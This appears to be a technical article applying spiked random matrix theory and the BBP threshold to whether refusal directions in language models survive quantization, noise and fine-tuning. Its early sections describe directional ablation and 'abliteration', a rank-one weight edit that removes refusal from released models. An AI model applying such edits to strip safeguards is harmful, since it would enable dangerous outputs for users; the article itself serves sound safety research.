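# When low-rank safety directions survive noise, quantization and fine-tuning: an analysis with spiked random matrices

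## Refusal directions, perturbations and the question of survival

A chat model refuses when it turns down a request, usually because its developers trained it to treat such requests as harmful. For example, a model asked how to build a bomb will apologise and give no instructions. Developers lose control of this behaviour when they release a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because anyone who downloads the weights can change them. People compress models to fit on a laptop or phone, and they train them further on their own data. Either change can weaken refusal without anyone intending it.

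Interpretability researchers have found that refusal in language models depends heavily on one or a few directions in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the reply. In random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries, a simple signal buried in noise can be recovered only if its strength exceeds a sharp threshold. The same threshold may mark the point at which noise, compression or further training erases refusal, but establishing this requires both mathematics and experiments.

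### The residual stream and its matrices

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each. Each layer adds its output to the token's starting values, and the running total is the residual stream, as described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At any layer, this list of d numbers is an activation, a vector in d-dimensional space, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the numbers, and the activation's component along it measures how strongly the pattern is present.

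Layers "read" from the stream and "write" to it through weight matrices, tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. According to Elhage and colleagues, what a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer removes it, so an early layer can pass information to a much later one. *Talking Heads*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper, traced a case of this in GPT-2, where a subspace of only three dimensions carries information between layers.

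Any weight matrix W breaks up into a sum of simple terms:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term multiplies the input's component along the direction v by s and outputs the result along the direction u. The numbers s are the singular values, conventionally listed from largest to smallest, and the rank of the matrix is the number that are nonzero. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have rank 4,096. A rank-one matrix has a single term, so its output always lies on the same line. A low-rank signal is a contribution to a matrix made up of one or a few such terms.

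### The refusal direction

The claim that refusal works through one direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which they posted in June 2024 and published at NeurIPS that year. Their recipe is short. Run the model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and record the residual stream at the end of each instruction. Let μ be the mean activation on the harmful set and ν the mean on the harmless set. The refusal direction is the difference in means:

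r = μ − ν

This gives a candidate for every layer, and the team kept the one that performed best on a separate validation set. We write r̂ for r scaled to length one.

Two interventions test whether the direction has any effect on the reply. Directional ablation removes it from an activation x:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The number r̂ᵀx is how much of the direction is present in x. The formula subtracts that much of r̂ from x and leaves everything perpendicular to r̂ unchanged. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token so that the model could never represent the direction. Activation addition instead adds r, giving x′ = x + r, at every token but only in the layer that r came from. Because r is a difference of means, adding it moves the average harmless activation exactly to the average harmful one.

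They tried both on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For ablation, they used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and scored the replies in two ways. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labels safe. Ablating one dimension among thousands blocked refusal across the whole range of models.

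In a preview post of April 2024, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the same team also tested addition on 128 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and found that adding the direction made models refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, answered a question about the use of games in teaching with "Gamification is not appropriate for educational purposes." The team called this result unsurprising, since earlier work had already raised refusal on harmless prompts by adding a harmfulness direction. Ablation is better evidence than addition because it tests whether the behaviour needs the direction, whereas adding a large enough vector can make a model do many things it would not otherwise do.

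The post also reports that the direction along which activations vary most is enough by itself to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and that after a certain layer it coincides with the difference in means. Random matrix theory deals with this kind of signal, in which a single dominant direction stands out from the rest of the variation.

The team cautioned that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal as such, and that future models might not show the same pattern. So far the basic effect has held up. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which analyses Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, again found that removing the direction lowers refusal and steering along it raises refusal. Removing it left answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects essentially unchanged. Later work found more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language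 Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions that all control refusal, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

Ablation can also be made permanent by replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW. This rank-one change to each matrix stops the model from writing along r̂, with no intervention needed while it runs. Users adapted this method under the name "abliteration". The project's supervisor later commented under the preview post that about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names.

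### What quantization and fine-tuning do to the weights

Abliteration is a deliberate attack on one direction. Most changes to a released model have other purposes, and the most common is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Kaya (2026) explains in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that a 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the original space. The distance between neighbouring values is the step size. Suppose a set of weights runs from −0.08 to 0.07. Sixteen evenly spaced values leave fifteen gaps, so the step is 0.01, and a weight of 0.034 becomes 0.03. Its rounding error is −0.004, and no weight can move by more than half a step. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the step is seventeen times smaller.

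A single outlier makes the rounding coarser. If the same set also contains a weight of 0.67, the step grows to 0.05 and 0.034 becomes 0.02. Quantizers therefore divide a matrix into groups and give each group its own scale. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) gives 128 as a typical group size. Storing the scales takes extra space, which in Kaya's main format, with groups of 64, raises the total from 4 bits per weight to 4.50. In 3-bit tests, *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) found that groups of 32 or 64 lost much less accuracy than groups of 1,024. At 2 bits the models stayed close to random guessing, and larger models did only slightly better.

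Quantizing a whole matrix W replaces it with W + E, where E is the rounding error. Nearly every entry of E is nonzero, and all of them are small.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples and replaces W by W + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight update. Full fine-tuning retrains all the parameters, which is expensive for a large model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, the low-rank adapter. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the update:

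y = Wx + BAx

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a matrix width of 4,096 and an adapter rank of 8 as typical. For a square matrix of that width, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in W, and ΔW has at most eight nonzero singular values. B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) notes, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. After training, the user can add BA to W, and the merged model requires the same amount of computation to run as the original.

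E and ΔW may be comparable in size, but their origins are very different. Fine-tuning changes the weights in order to change the model's replies, while rounding to the nearest value is done without regard to its effect on them.

### Counting successful attacks

Researchers usually compare a model's refusals before and after such a change using the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils under a stated test. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) define the common version in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. For each of n requests, the tester collects up to K replies, and a judge marks each reply as a success or a failure. The ASR is the number of requests with at least one success, divided by n.

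The measured success rate depends heavily on both K and the judge. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, then 90 attempts succeed at least once about 60% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues showed the effect of the judge by testing an attack that puts the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. On 50 requests to each of three models, the attack scored 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. Of the 50 replies they inspected from one of the models, Vicuna, 31 merely translated the request back into English, which may explain the gap. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also describes success rates from different benchmarks as difficult to compare. A rate for a quantized or fine-tuned model is therefore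 informative only when compared with the rate for the original, measured with the same prompts, number of attempts and judge.

### Is there a breaking point?

Enough noise in a model's weights will make it produce nonsense and lose refusal along with its other abilities. At lower noise levels, while the model still writes fluently, refusal might weaken in proportion to the noise, or it might hold until a critical level and then collapse, as signal recovery does at the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) threshold in random matrix theory. A sharp threshold would let developers who ship compressed models calculate in advance how many bits are safe. If refusal weakens gradually, there is no such cutoff, and somebody has to test every copy.

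Both pictures assume that the amount of noise is what matters. But abliteration removes refusal with a rank-one change to each matrix, so a change in the right place can remove it when a far larger one elsewhere would not. Kaya distinguishes two possible explanations. Refusal may react to any perturbation as large as the one 4-bit quantization causes, or only to that particular pattern of rounding errors. A noise threshold is useful mainly in the first case.

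"Survival" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the direction can still be found in the perturbed matrix (recovery), that the signal still reaches the later layers that use it (transmission), or that the model still refuses (behaviour). A toy model with two-component activations is enough to show how these differ. The matrix diag(a, b) multiplies the first component by a and the second by b, and the refusal signal comes from M = diag(10, 0). A harmful prompt is represented by (1, 0), which M maps to (10, 0). A later layer uses the first component as the refusal score, while the compliance score stays at 6. The decision margin, which is the refusal score minus the compliance score, is then 4, so the model refuses.

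| Change to the toy model | Leading direction of M | Signal that arrives | Decision margin | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | first component | 10 | +4 | refuses |
| M becomes diag(5, 1) | first component | 5 | −1 | complies |
| M becomes diag(10, 12) | second component | 10 | +4 | refuses |
| M stays as it is, but a layer in between cancels nine tenths of the first component | first component | 1 | −5 | complies |

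With diag(5, 1), the largest singular value still belongs to the refusal direction. Recovery is therefore perfect, with an overlap (the squared cosine between the true and recovered directions) of 1. But the model complies anyway, because the remaining half of the signal is too little to meet the margin.

The matrix diag(10, 12) gives the opposite result. Anyone who takes its leading singular direction for the refusal direction picks the wrong one, with an overlap of 0, and yet the model refuses exactly as before. The later layer never has to search for the direction, because its own weights already fix which component it reads. (In so small a matrix the true direction is easy to spot in second place. Among thousands of noise terms it would not be.)

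In the last row, recovery succeeds because M is intact, but transmission fails. Directional ablation in a running model is the extreme case, since it leaves every weight unchanged but blocks the entire signal.

The BBP threshold concerns whether a direction can be recovered from the perturbed weights. Predicting whether the model will still refuse also requires knowing how much of the signal gets through and how wide the margin was before the perturbation.

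Real models show similar gaps. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studied a preference that a model had picked up "subliminally", from training data with no visible connection to it. The preference stayed about the same at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the HQQ quantizer amplified it and NF4 suppressed it, although the internal signals that the study measured were largely intact in both. Because the study tested a preference rather than refusal, it shows only that the gap can occur. Kaya studied refusal itself, in three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Rounding moved the activations along the refusal direction in the 4-bit copies whose refusals changed, but also in copies whose refusals did not. The size of that movement did not predict which copies would behave differently.

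## When a low-rank signal can be recovered from a noisy matrix

The spiked matrix model adds a rank-one signal, the spike, to a large matrix of random numbers. The task is to find the direction of the spike from the sum alone. The standard method, principal component analysis (PCA), estimates it as the leading singular vector of the sum. Random matrix theory gives the accuracy of that estimate exactly if the matrix is large and the noise meets certain conditions.

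### The bulk of a pure noise matrix

Take a matrix X with n rows and m columns, where n is at most m, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean zero and variance 1/m. The singular values hardly change from one draw to the next. With γ = n/m, they fill the interval from 1 − √γ to 1 + √γ, and as the matrix grows their density at a point x in that interval approaches

f(x) = √(4γ − (x² − 1 − γ)²) / (πγx)

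This is the Marchenko–Pastur law, which many texts state for the squared singular values instead. The interval is called the bulk, and its upper end is the bulk edge. For a square matrix, γ = 1 and the density simplifies to √(4 − x²)/π between 0 and 2.

In a square matrix of width 4,096, for example, the entries have a standard deviation of 1/64. Multiplying a typical vector of length one by X gives a vector of length about one. A few special inputs of length one give an output nearly twice as long, and no such input gives an output noticeably longer than that.

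The variance of 1/m is a convenient normalization. If the entries have standard deviation s instead, every singular value and every threshold below is multiplied by s√m.

### Adding a spike

Now add the signal:

Y = X + θuvᵀ

Here u and v are unit vectors chosen independently of X, and θ is the strength of the spike. In the example of width 4,096, a spike with θ = 1 has entries typically 64 times smaller than those of the noise, and it contributes about one part in 4,096 to the sum of the squared entries. But all of its strength lies along a single pair of directions, while the noise spreads over thousands.

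Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2012), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derived how the largest singular value and its vectors depend on θ. For a square matrix, the BBP threshold is θ = 1. Below it, the largest singular value stays at the bulk edge and its singular vectors have no overlap with u and v. Above it, the largest singular value leaves the bulk and settles at θ + 1/θ, and its left and right singular vectors each have an overlap of 1 − 1/θ² with u and v, respectively.

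| Spike strength θ | Largest singular value | Overlap | Angle between true and recovered direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 0 | 90° |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 | 65° |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 42° |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 19° |

Accuracy falls continuously as θ approaches the sharp threshold at θ = 1. Doubling the noise has the same effect as halving θ, so a spike that starts at θ = 3 falls to 1.5, and its overlap drops from 0.89 to 0.56 while it is still well above the threshold. The overlap then falls increasingly steeply, reaching zero at the threshold. If a model's refusals depended on this overlap, they would weaken long before θ reached 1.

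The outlier is also a poor indicator of the signal. It lies only (θ − 1)²/θ above the edge, which is less than 0.01 at θ = 1.1. Its position also exceeds θ, because noise adds to the signal's apparent strength, so recovering θ from an outlier measured at σ requires the correction θ = (σ + √(σ² − 4))/2.

If a matrix has several spikes and their number stays fixed as the matrix grows, each spike produces its own outlier at a position determined by its strength. When two spikes are equally strong, the formulas determine only how much the singular vectors overlap with the plane the spikes span, and the singular vectors need not align with either spike.

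### Rectangular matrices and covariance matrices

For other shapes, the formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi depend on γ:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Threshold | θ = γ^(1/4) |
| Outlier above the threshold | √((1 + θ²)(γ + θ²)) / θ |
| Overlap with u (n entries) | 1 − γ(1 + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + γ)) |
| Overlap with v (m entries) | 1 − (γ + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + 1)) |

With four times as many columns as rows, γ is 1/4, the bulk ends at 1.5 and the threshold is about 0.71. A spike of strength 1 then produces an outlier at 1.58. The overlap is 0.60 for u and 0.375 for v, which is lower because v has more entries to estimate from the same data. In the original units, where each entry has standard deviation s, the threshold is s(nm)^(1/4).

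The threshold is named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who studied a different-looking problem in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Their data consisted of m samples with n measurements each. In *Discontinuous BBP transitions*, Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues (2026) trace the phenomenon further back, to work on disordered magnets in the 1970s and on unsupervised learning in 1994.

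In the covariance problem, the samples have variance 1 in every direction except u, where the variance is ℓ. The observer computes the sample covariance matrix and takes its leading eigenvector. Its eigenvalue leaves the bulk if

ℓ − 1 > √γ

and settles at ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)). With four times as many samples as measurements, the variance along u has to be more than 1.5 times that in other directions. With equal numbers it has to be more than double.

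The two forms describe the same situation. Each sample is pure noise plus a random multiple of u. Placed side by side, the samples form the matrix X + θuvᵀ (up to the scale factor 1/√m), where v lists the random multiples. The spike raises the variance along u from 1 to 1 + θ², so ℓ − 1 = θ², and a threshold of √γ for ℓ − 1 is a threshold of γ^(1/4) for θ. With ℓ = 1 + θ², the outlier eigenvalue equals the square of the outlier singular value in the table, and the overlap with u is the same in both forms. *Detection problems in the spiked matrix models* (Jung, Chung and Lee, 2023) presents the two forms together, with λ standing for θ². Thresholds from papers that use different forms have to be converted this way before they can be compared.

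### Why there is a threshold

The reason is easiest to see for symmetric matrices, for which Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, give a short argument. Let X now be a symmetric noise matrix with entries of variance 1/n. Its eigenvalues a₁, …, aₙ fill the interval from −2 to 2, with a density in the shape of a semicircle. Add the spike θuuᵀ, and suppose that the sum has an eigenvalue λ outside the bulk, with eigenvector w. Then

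(X + θuuᵀ)w = λw

Moving X to the right-hand side gives θ(uᵀw)u = (λ − X)w, so w is proportional to (λ − X)⁻¹u. Multiplying by uᵀ and cancelling the common factor leaves

uᵀ(λ − X)⁻¹u = 1/θ

Written out in the eigenvectors of X, the left-hand side is the sum of uₖ²/(λ − aₖ), where uₖ is the component of u along the k-th eigenvector. Since u has nothing to do with X, it is spread evenly and each uₖ² is close to 1/n. The sum is then just the average of 1/(λ − a) over all noise eigenvalues, a function known as the Cauchy transform g of the noise. The outlier has to satisfy

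g(λ) = 1/θ

To the right of the bulk, g decreases towards zero, so it is largest at the edge. For semicircular noise, g(λ) = (λ − √(λ² − 4))/2, which equals 1 at the edge λ = 2. If θ is above 1, the equation g(λ) = 1/θ has the solution λ = θ + 1/θ. If θ is below 1, 1/θ is larger than any value g takes there, so there is no outlier.

The threshold exists because g is finite at the edge. Each term 1/(λ − a) grows without bound as λ approaches a, but so few eigenvalues lie close to the edge that the average stays bounded. A finite matrix has no exact cut-off, because its sum goes to infinity at the top noise eigenvalue and the equation therefore always has a solution above it. For a weak spike, however, that solution is almost indistinguishable from the noise.

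The overlap follows from the same calculation. The eigenvector w contains the k-th noise eigenvector with weight uₖ/(λ − aₖ). When λ is far from the bulk, these weights are nearly proportional to uₖ and w is close to u. As λ approaches the edge, the noise eigenvectors nearest to it take over. Normalising w gives

overlap = −1/(θ²g′(λ))

where g′ is the slope of g. At the outlier of semicircular noise the slope is 1/(1 − θ²), and the overlap comes out as 1 − 1/θ², the same as in the square non-symmetric case. For rectangular matrices the argument is similar, with the product of two such averages, one for the rows and one for the columns, equal to 1/θ².

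### How finite size blurs the threshold

In a finite noise matrix, the largest eigenvalue varies slightly around the edge. This variation follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose width shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3). For n = 4,096, n^(−2/3) is 1/256, or about 0.004. A spike with θ = 1.1 produces an outlier only 0.009 above the edge, so at this size the outlier is hard to distinguish from an unusually large noise eigenvalue.

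Bao and Wang (2020), in *Eigenvector distribution in the critical regime of BBP transition*, worked out how the eigenvectors behave near the threshold. The transition takes place over strengths of the form θ = 1 + a·n^(−1/3), where a is a fixed number of either sign. Within this window the overlap is random and of order n^(−1/3). For n = 4,096, n^(−1/3) is 1/16, so the window covers roughly 0.94 to 1.06, and the typical overlap is hundreds of times larger than the 1/4,096 expected from a random direction. The second and third eigenvectors also tilt towards the spike, so part of the signal is spread over several eigenvectors. The proof covers only complex Hermitian matrices. Real symmetric matrices, which are closer to those in a language model, need other methods.

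Well above the threshold, the outlier is normally distributed around its predicted position, with a width proportional to n^(−1/2). Finite-size corrections are therefore small for matrices thousands of entries wide. At n = 64, however, n^(−1/3) is 1/4, and the transition is too gradual to give a sharp threshold.

### What other estimators can do

The threshold described so far applies to one method. Another method may do better, depending on the noise and on what the observer knows about the signal.

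*Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (2018) proves that, for a symmetric matrix with Gaussian noise, no test can reliably tell a spiked matrix from pure noise below θ = 1 if u is a uniformly random direction or consists of random signs. Jung and colleagues constructed a test that uses all the singular values and still beats guessing below the threshold, though it can only hint that a spike is present and does not estimate its direction. For a square Gaussian matrix with θ = 0.8, their formula puts the sum of the test's false-alarm and miss rates at about 0.80, compared with 1 for a coin toss.

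Non-Gaussian noise leaves more room. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* shows that under mild conditions PCA on the raw matrix is then never optimal, because the observer can first apply a suitable function to every entry. If p is the density of the noise entries, scaled to variance 1, the best function is −p′/p. According to Jung and colleagues, this multiplies θ² by the Fisher information of the noise,

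F = ∫ p′(x)²/p(x) dx

which equals 1 for Gaussian noise and is larger for anything else. The threshold for a square matrix drops from 1 to 1/√F. The gain may be small or very large. For noise with a logistic distribution, which looks much like a Gaussian with heavier tails, F is about 1.10 and the threshold is 0.95. Suppose instead that every noise entry lies close to one of two values, with a scatter of only 0.1 around each. Then F is about 100 and the threshold falls to about 0.1, since the observer can subtract the nearer value and work with what is left. (Rounding a spiked matrix to a grid is also a function applied entry by entry, though not one chosen to maximise F.)

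Structure in the signal can also help. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization*, an earlier version of that work (2016), considers a spike whose entries are mostly zero. If fewer than about 9% are nonzero, recovery is possible below the PCA threshold, though not necessarily with a fast algorithm.

The largest gain comes from knowing one of the two directions. Suppose that the observer knows v and wants u. Multiplying by v gives

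Yv = Xv + θu

In a square matrix, Xv is a random vector of length about 1, so the overlap between Yv and u is about θ²/(1 + θ²). This is positive for any nonzero θ, so there is no threshold. At θ = 0.8, where PCA finds nothing, the overlap is about 0.39. The method Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction has a similar advantage over PCA, because it starts from prompts that people have already sorted into harmful and harmless.

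An observer who knows both directions can compute uᵀYv, which equals θ with a random error of about 1/√m. For m = 4,096, a spike of strength 0.8 is 51 standard deviations above zero. Independent noise of this kind leaves a spike below the BBP threshold in the matrix at its original strength, although a search without prior knowledge of the directions fails to find it.

### When the signal depends on the noise

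The derivation assumed that u is spread evenly over the eigenvectors of the noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi guarantee this by requiring that the signal and noise are independent and that rotation leaves the distribution of at least one of them unchanged. The noise entries need not be exactly Gaussian, since other independent entries with light enough tails give eigenvectors that are nearly as evenly spread.

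If the signal depends on the noise, recovery can depend on how the spike lines up with the noise, even when the spike's strength and rank and the noise matrix stay the same. If the spike lies exactly along the leading pair of singular vectors of a square noise matrix, the combined singular value is 2 + θ, and PCA recovers the direction perfectly for every positive θ. A spike along a pair in the middle of the bulk, with singular value 0.5, raises that value to 0.5 + θ. PCA misses this spike until θ passes 1.5, when the overlap jumps from 0 to 1. A weak spike along the leading pair but with the opposite sign lowers that pair's singular value and produces no outlier.

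If the signal and the noise are not independent, the general theory gives only inequalities, such as the bound that the largest singular value of their sum cannot exceed 2 + θ. Rounding error might be nearly independent of the signal under some conditions, but independence is harder to justify for training, because the spikes that form depend on the weights already in place.

### Uneven noise

The standard formulas also assume that every noise entry has the same variance. Ferreira and Metz (2026), in *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model*, dropped this assumption for symmetric matrices. They gave each row i a random positive number Sᵢ and set the variance of the entry in row i and column j to SᵢSⱼ/n, so that some rows and columns are noisier than others. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for an average over S, they first solve

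q = ⟨S/(λ − qS)⟩

for q at each position λ. The bulk edge is where ⟨S²/(λ − qS)²⟩ = 1, and a spike produces an outlier where ⟨1/(λ − qS)⟩ = 1/θ. The threshold is the θ at which the two positions coincide. If S is always 1, this reproduces the edge at 2 and the threshold at 1.

Now let S vary uniformly between 0 and 2. The average variance of an entry is still 1/n, but solving the equations gives a higher edge, at about 2.41, and a higher threshold, at about 1.50. The noisiest rows and columns push the edge out, so a spike must be stronger to stand out beyond it. PCA therefore can't recover a spike of strength 1.3. Its overlap is zero, whereas a calculation using only the average variance would predict 0.41.

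Ferreira and Metz conclude that uneven noise can also make a signal easier to detect. They drew S from a power law on an interval centred at 1 and varied the interval's width. When the distribution was flat or favoured large values, widening the interval always raised the threshold. When it favoured small values, the threshold first rose and then fell, rapidly for the most extreme shapes. But in this case the average of S also drops as the interval widens, so at least part of the benefit comes from there being less noise overall.

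An observer who knows the variances can try to correct for them, for example by dividing each entry by the standard deviation of its noise. *Computational and statistical lower bounds for low-rank estimation under general inhomogeneous noise* (2025) points out that neither this whitening nor plain PCA is optimal. A better method also computes a leading eigenvector, but of a different matrix built from the data and the variances. It came out of research on an iterative algorithm called approximate message passing.

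The extreme case is noise that affects only a few entries. *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference* (2025) examines how much is lost by applying ordinary PCA to such a matrix and calculates the new threshold. Ferreira and Metz note that sparse noise can itself have very large eigenvalues. These can prevent the signal from ever separating from the noise.

### Transitions that jump

In the standard model, the overlap rises from zero as θ passes the threshold. Mathematicians and physicists have found two ways it can jump instead.

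The leading singular vector can go abruptly from having no overlap with the signal to having a large one if the noise has an outlier of its own. Suppose that the noise matrix has a bulk ending at 2 and a single outlier at 3. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi observed that such an outlier stays where it is, and that the spike adds another at its usual position, θ + 1/θ. A spike with θ = 1.5 therefore produces a singular value of 2.17, which is above the bulk but below the noise outlier, so the leading singular vector still belongs to the noise and has no overlap with the signal. The spike's singular value becomes the largest when it exceeds 3, at θ = 2.62, and the overlap of the leading vector then jumps from 0 to 0.85. The top two vectors together would show the signal emerging gradually from θ = 1 onwards.

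Casaburi and Vivo (2026), in *Eigenvalue Crossings and Discontinuous BBP Transitions in Spiked Euclidean Random Matrices*, derived such a jump for noise whose entries are not independent. They placed points at random in space and made each entry a function of the positions of two points, so entries in the same row or column are correlated. They used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but its predictions agree closely with their simulations. Whenever their model has a transition, it is a jump. In some cases there is no threshold, and PCA picks up part of the signal at any positive strength. Which case applies depends partly on the mean of the spike's entries and on the noise's own leading directions. They report that earlier work on sparse noise had found the same change of ranking.

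The other route depends on the shape of the bulk edge. The overlap is −1/(θ²g′), where −g′ is the average of 1/(λ − a)² over the noise eigenvalues a. With a semicircle or Marchenko–Pastur bulk, this average goes to infinity as λ approaches the edge, so the overlap starts from zero. If fewer eigenvalues lie near the edge, the average stays finite and the overlap at the threshold is already positive. If the density at a small distance t below the edge is proportional to tᵖ, the conditions given by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi and by Bocchi and colleagues separate the cases as follows.

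| Exponent p at the bulk edge | Threshold | Overlap just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 0 | none, every spike produces an outlier | no threshold to cross |
| 0 < p ≤ 1 (the standard models have p = 1/2) | positive | rises from zero |
| p > 1 | positive | jumps to a positive value |

A random rotation matrix is an even more extreme case than the first row. All its singular values equal 1, so the bulk is a single point. A spike of strength 0.1 produces an outlier at 1.05, with an overlap slightly above one half.

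Bocchi and colleagues produced jumps in two kinds of matrix: a symmetric Gaussian matrix with random numbers added to its diagonal, and a covariance matrix built from samples with unequal weights. The jump requires that few of the random numbers or weights lie near their maximum and that they vary enough to determine the shape of the edge. In one of their simulated examples, the diagonal numbers range from 0 to 5 with a density that falls off quadratically near 5, and the Gaussian part has variance 2/n. Their formulas place the threshold at θ = 3.33, where the overlap jumps from 0 to 0.57. *Large Deviations in Switching Diffusion* (2026) found the same dividing line at p = 1 in a model of particles that switch between fast and slow diffusion.

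Such jumps are sharp only in the infinite limit, and finite size blurs them more than it blurs the standard transition. For p = 2, the largest noise eigenvalue typically lies a distance of order n^(−1/3) below the edge, whereas in the standard case it varies by order n^(−2/3). For n = 4,096, these scales are 1/16 and 1/256. The spike can exceed the largest noise eigenvalue before reaching the theoretical edge, so PCA starts to recover the signal below the predicted threshold, at a point that varies strongly from matrix to matrix. A test on one matrix near such a threshold therefore does not reliably predict the result for another, even if the noise in both has the same distribution.

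## Which part of a language model is the signal and which is the noise

The BBP threshold applies to the sum of a low-rank signal and a noise matrix with known statistics. A language model's weights are not already split into these two parts. Suppose a developer takes pretrained weights W₀, aligns the model with an update ΔW and releases a quantized copy. The copy's weights are W₀ + ΔW + E, where E is the quantization error. Further fine-tuning adds another update, ΔW′. Researchers have treated different terms of this sum as the signal and the noise, and the meaning of the threshold depends on which terms they choose.

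| Signal | Noise | Question the threshold answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment update ΔW | Rounding error E | Can someone who has the pretrained weights still find the main directions of the update in the quantized copy? |
| Alignment update ΔW | Pretrained weights W₀ | Does the update show up in the finished weights, for someone who does not have the pretrained ones? |
| Concentrated part of a later update ΔW′ | The rest of ΔW′ | Does a later fine-tune have a dominant direction, for example one that removes refusal? |

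All three questions are about recovery. In each, "the update" counts as the signal, although refusal may be only a small part of what alignment training changes.

### Rounding error as the noise

Anyone who has W₀ can subtract it from the quantized weights, which leaves ΔW + E. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *DAQ* that E can overwhelm ΔW because training changes most weights only slightly. In their example, training raises a pretrained weight from 5.0 to 5.3, and rounding to the nearest integer returns it to 5.

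One test used DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, fine-tuned to answer in a distinctive style and then compressed to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Compression with one standard method lowered the style score from 1.71 to 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model had scored 0.22 before fine-tuning. General ability hardly changed. The cosine between the original fine-tuning update and what was left of it after rounding, each treated as one long list of numbers, was only 0.24.

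PCA can still recover the leading directions when the cosine is this low. If E is independent of ΔW, a cosine of 0.24 means that E's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is about four times that of ΔW. But E is spread over thousands of directions. In a square matrix of width 4,096, a direction with 4.2% of the update's squared norm would still be 3.2 times as strong as the BBP threshold requires, and PCA would recover it with an overlap of 0.90.

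In this experiment, however, the rounding error was not independent of the update. When Yu and colleagues chose the grid that minimised the error, the error's norm fell by as much as 41%. If the error had been independent, the cosine would have risen to about 0.39, but it stayed at 0.24 and the style score dropped to 0.26. The smaller error must therefore have pointed partly against the update. One likely reason is that DeepSeek had released the pretrained weights in FP8, so they already lay on an 8-bit grid and rounding could return slightly changed weights to their original values.

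*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* found much better preservation at 4 bits. It compared the quantized fine-tuned model with the quantized original and measured how much of the update remained along its own direction. Both HQQ and NF4 kept more than 99%, and their rounding errors differed in size by at most 4%. Yet the preference rose to about 1.3 times its original strength under HQQ and fell to about 0.3 times under NF4, so this mapping cannot predict behaviour by itself. The mapping also depends on E behaving like random noise, which is truer of some quantizers and weights than others.

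### Pretrained weights as the noise

An observer who doesn't have W₀ has to look for the update ΔW in the sum W₀ + ΔW. The theory fits this case best at the start of training, when the weights are random. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) treats a gradient update as a low-rank spike on random initial weights and shows how an outlier aligned with the training signal emerges from the bulk. Pretrained weights, however, already contain much structure, so their singular values do not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law.

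Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, dealt with this by computing the threshold from the singular values σᵢ of the actual matrix. For a square matrix, the critical strength is

θ = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z lies just above the largest singular value. This is the same condition that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derived, but with measured values in place of a theoretical bulk. The exact position of z is a choice, because φ goes to infinity at the largest singular value itself. Moving z between 0.01% and 3% above that value changed the threshold by a median factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the main models.

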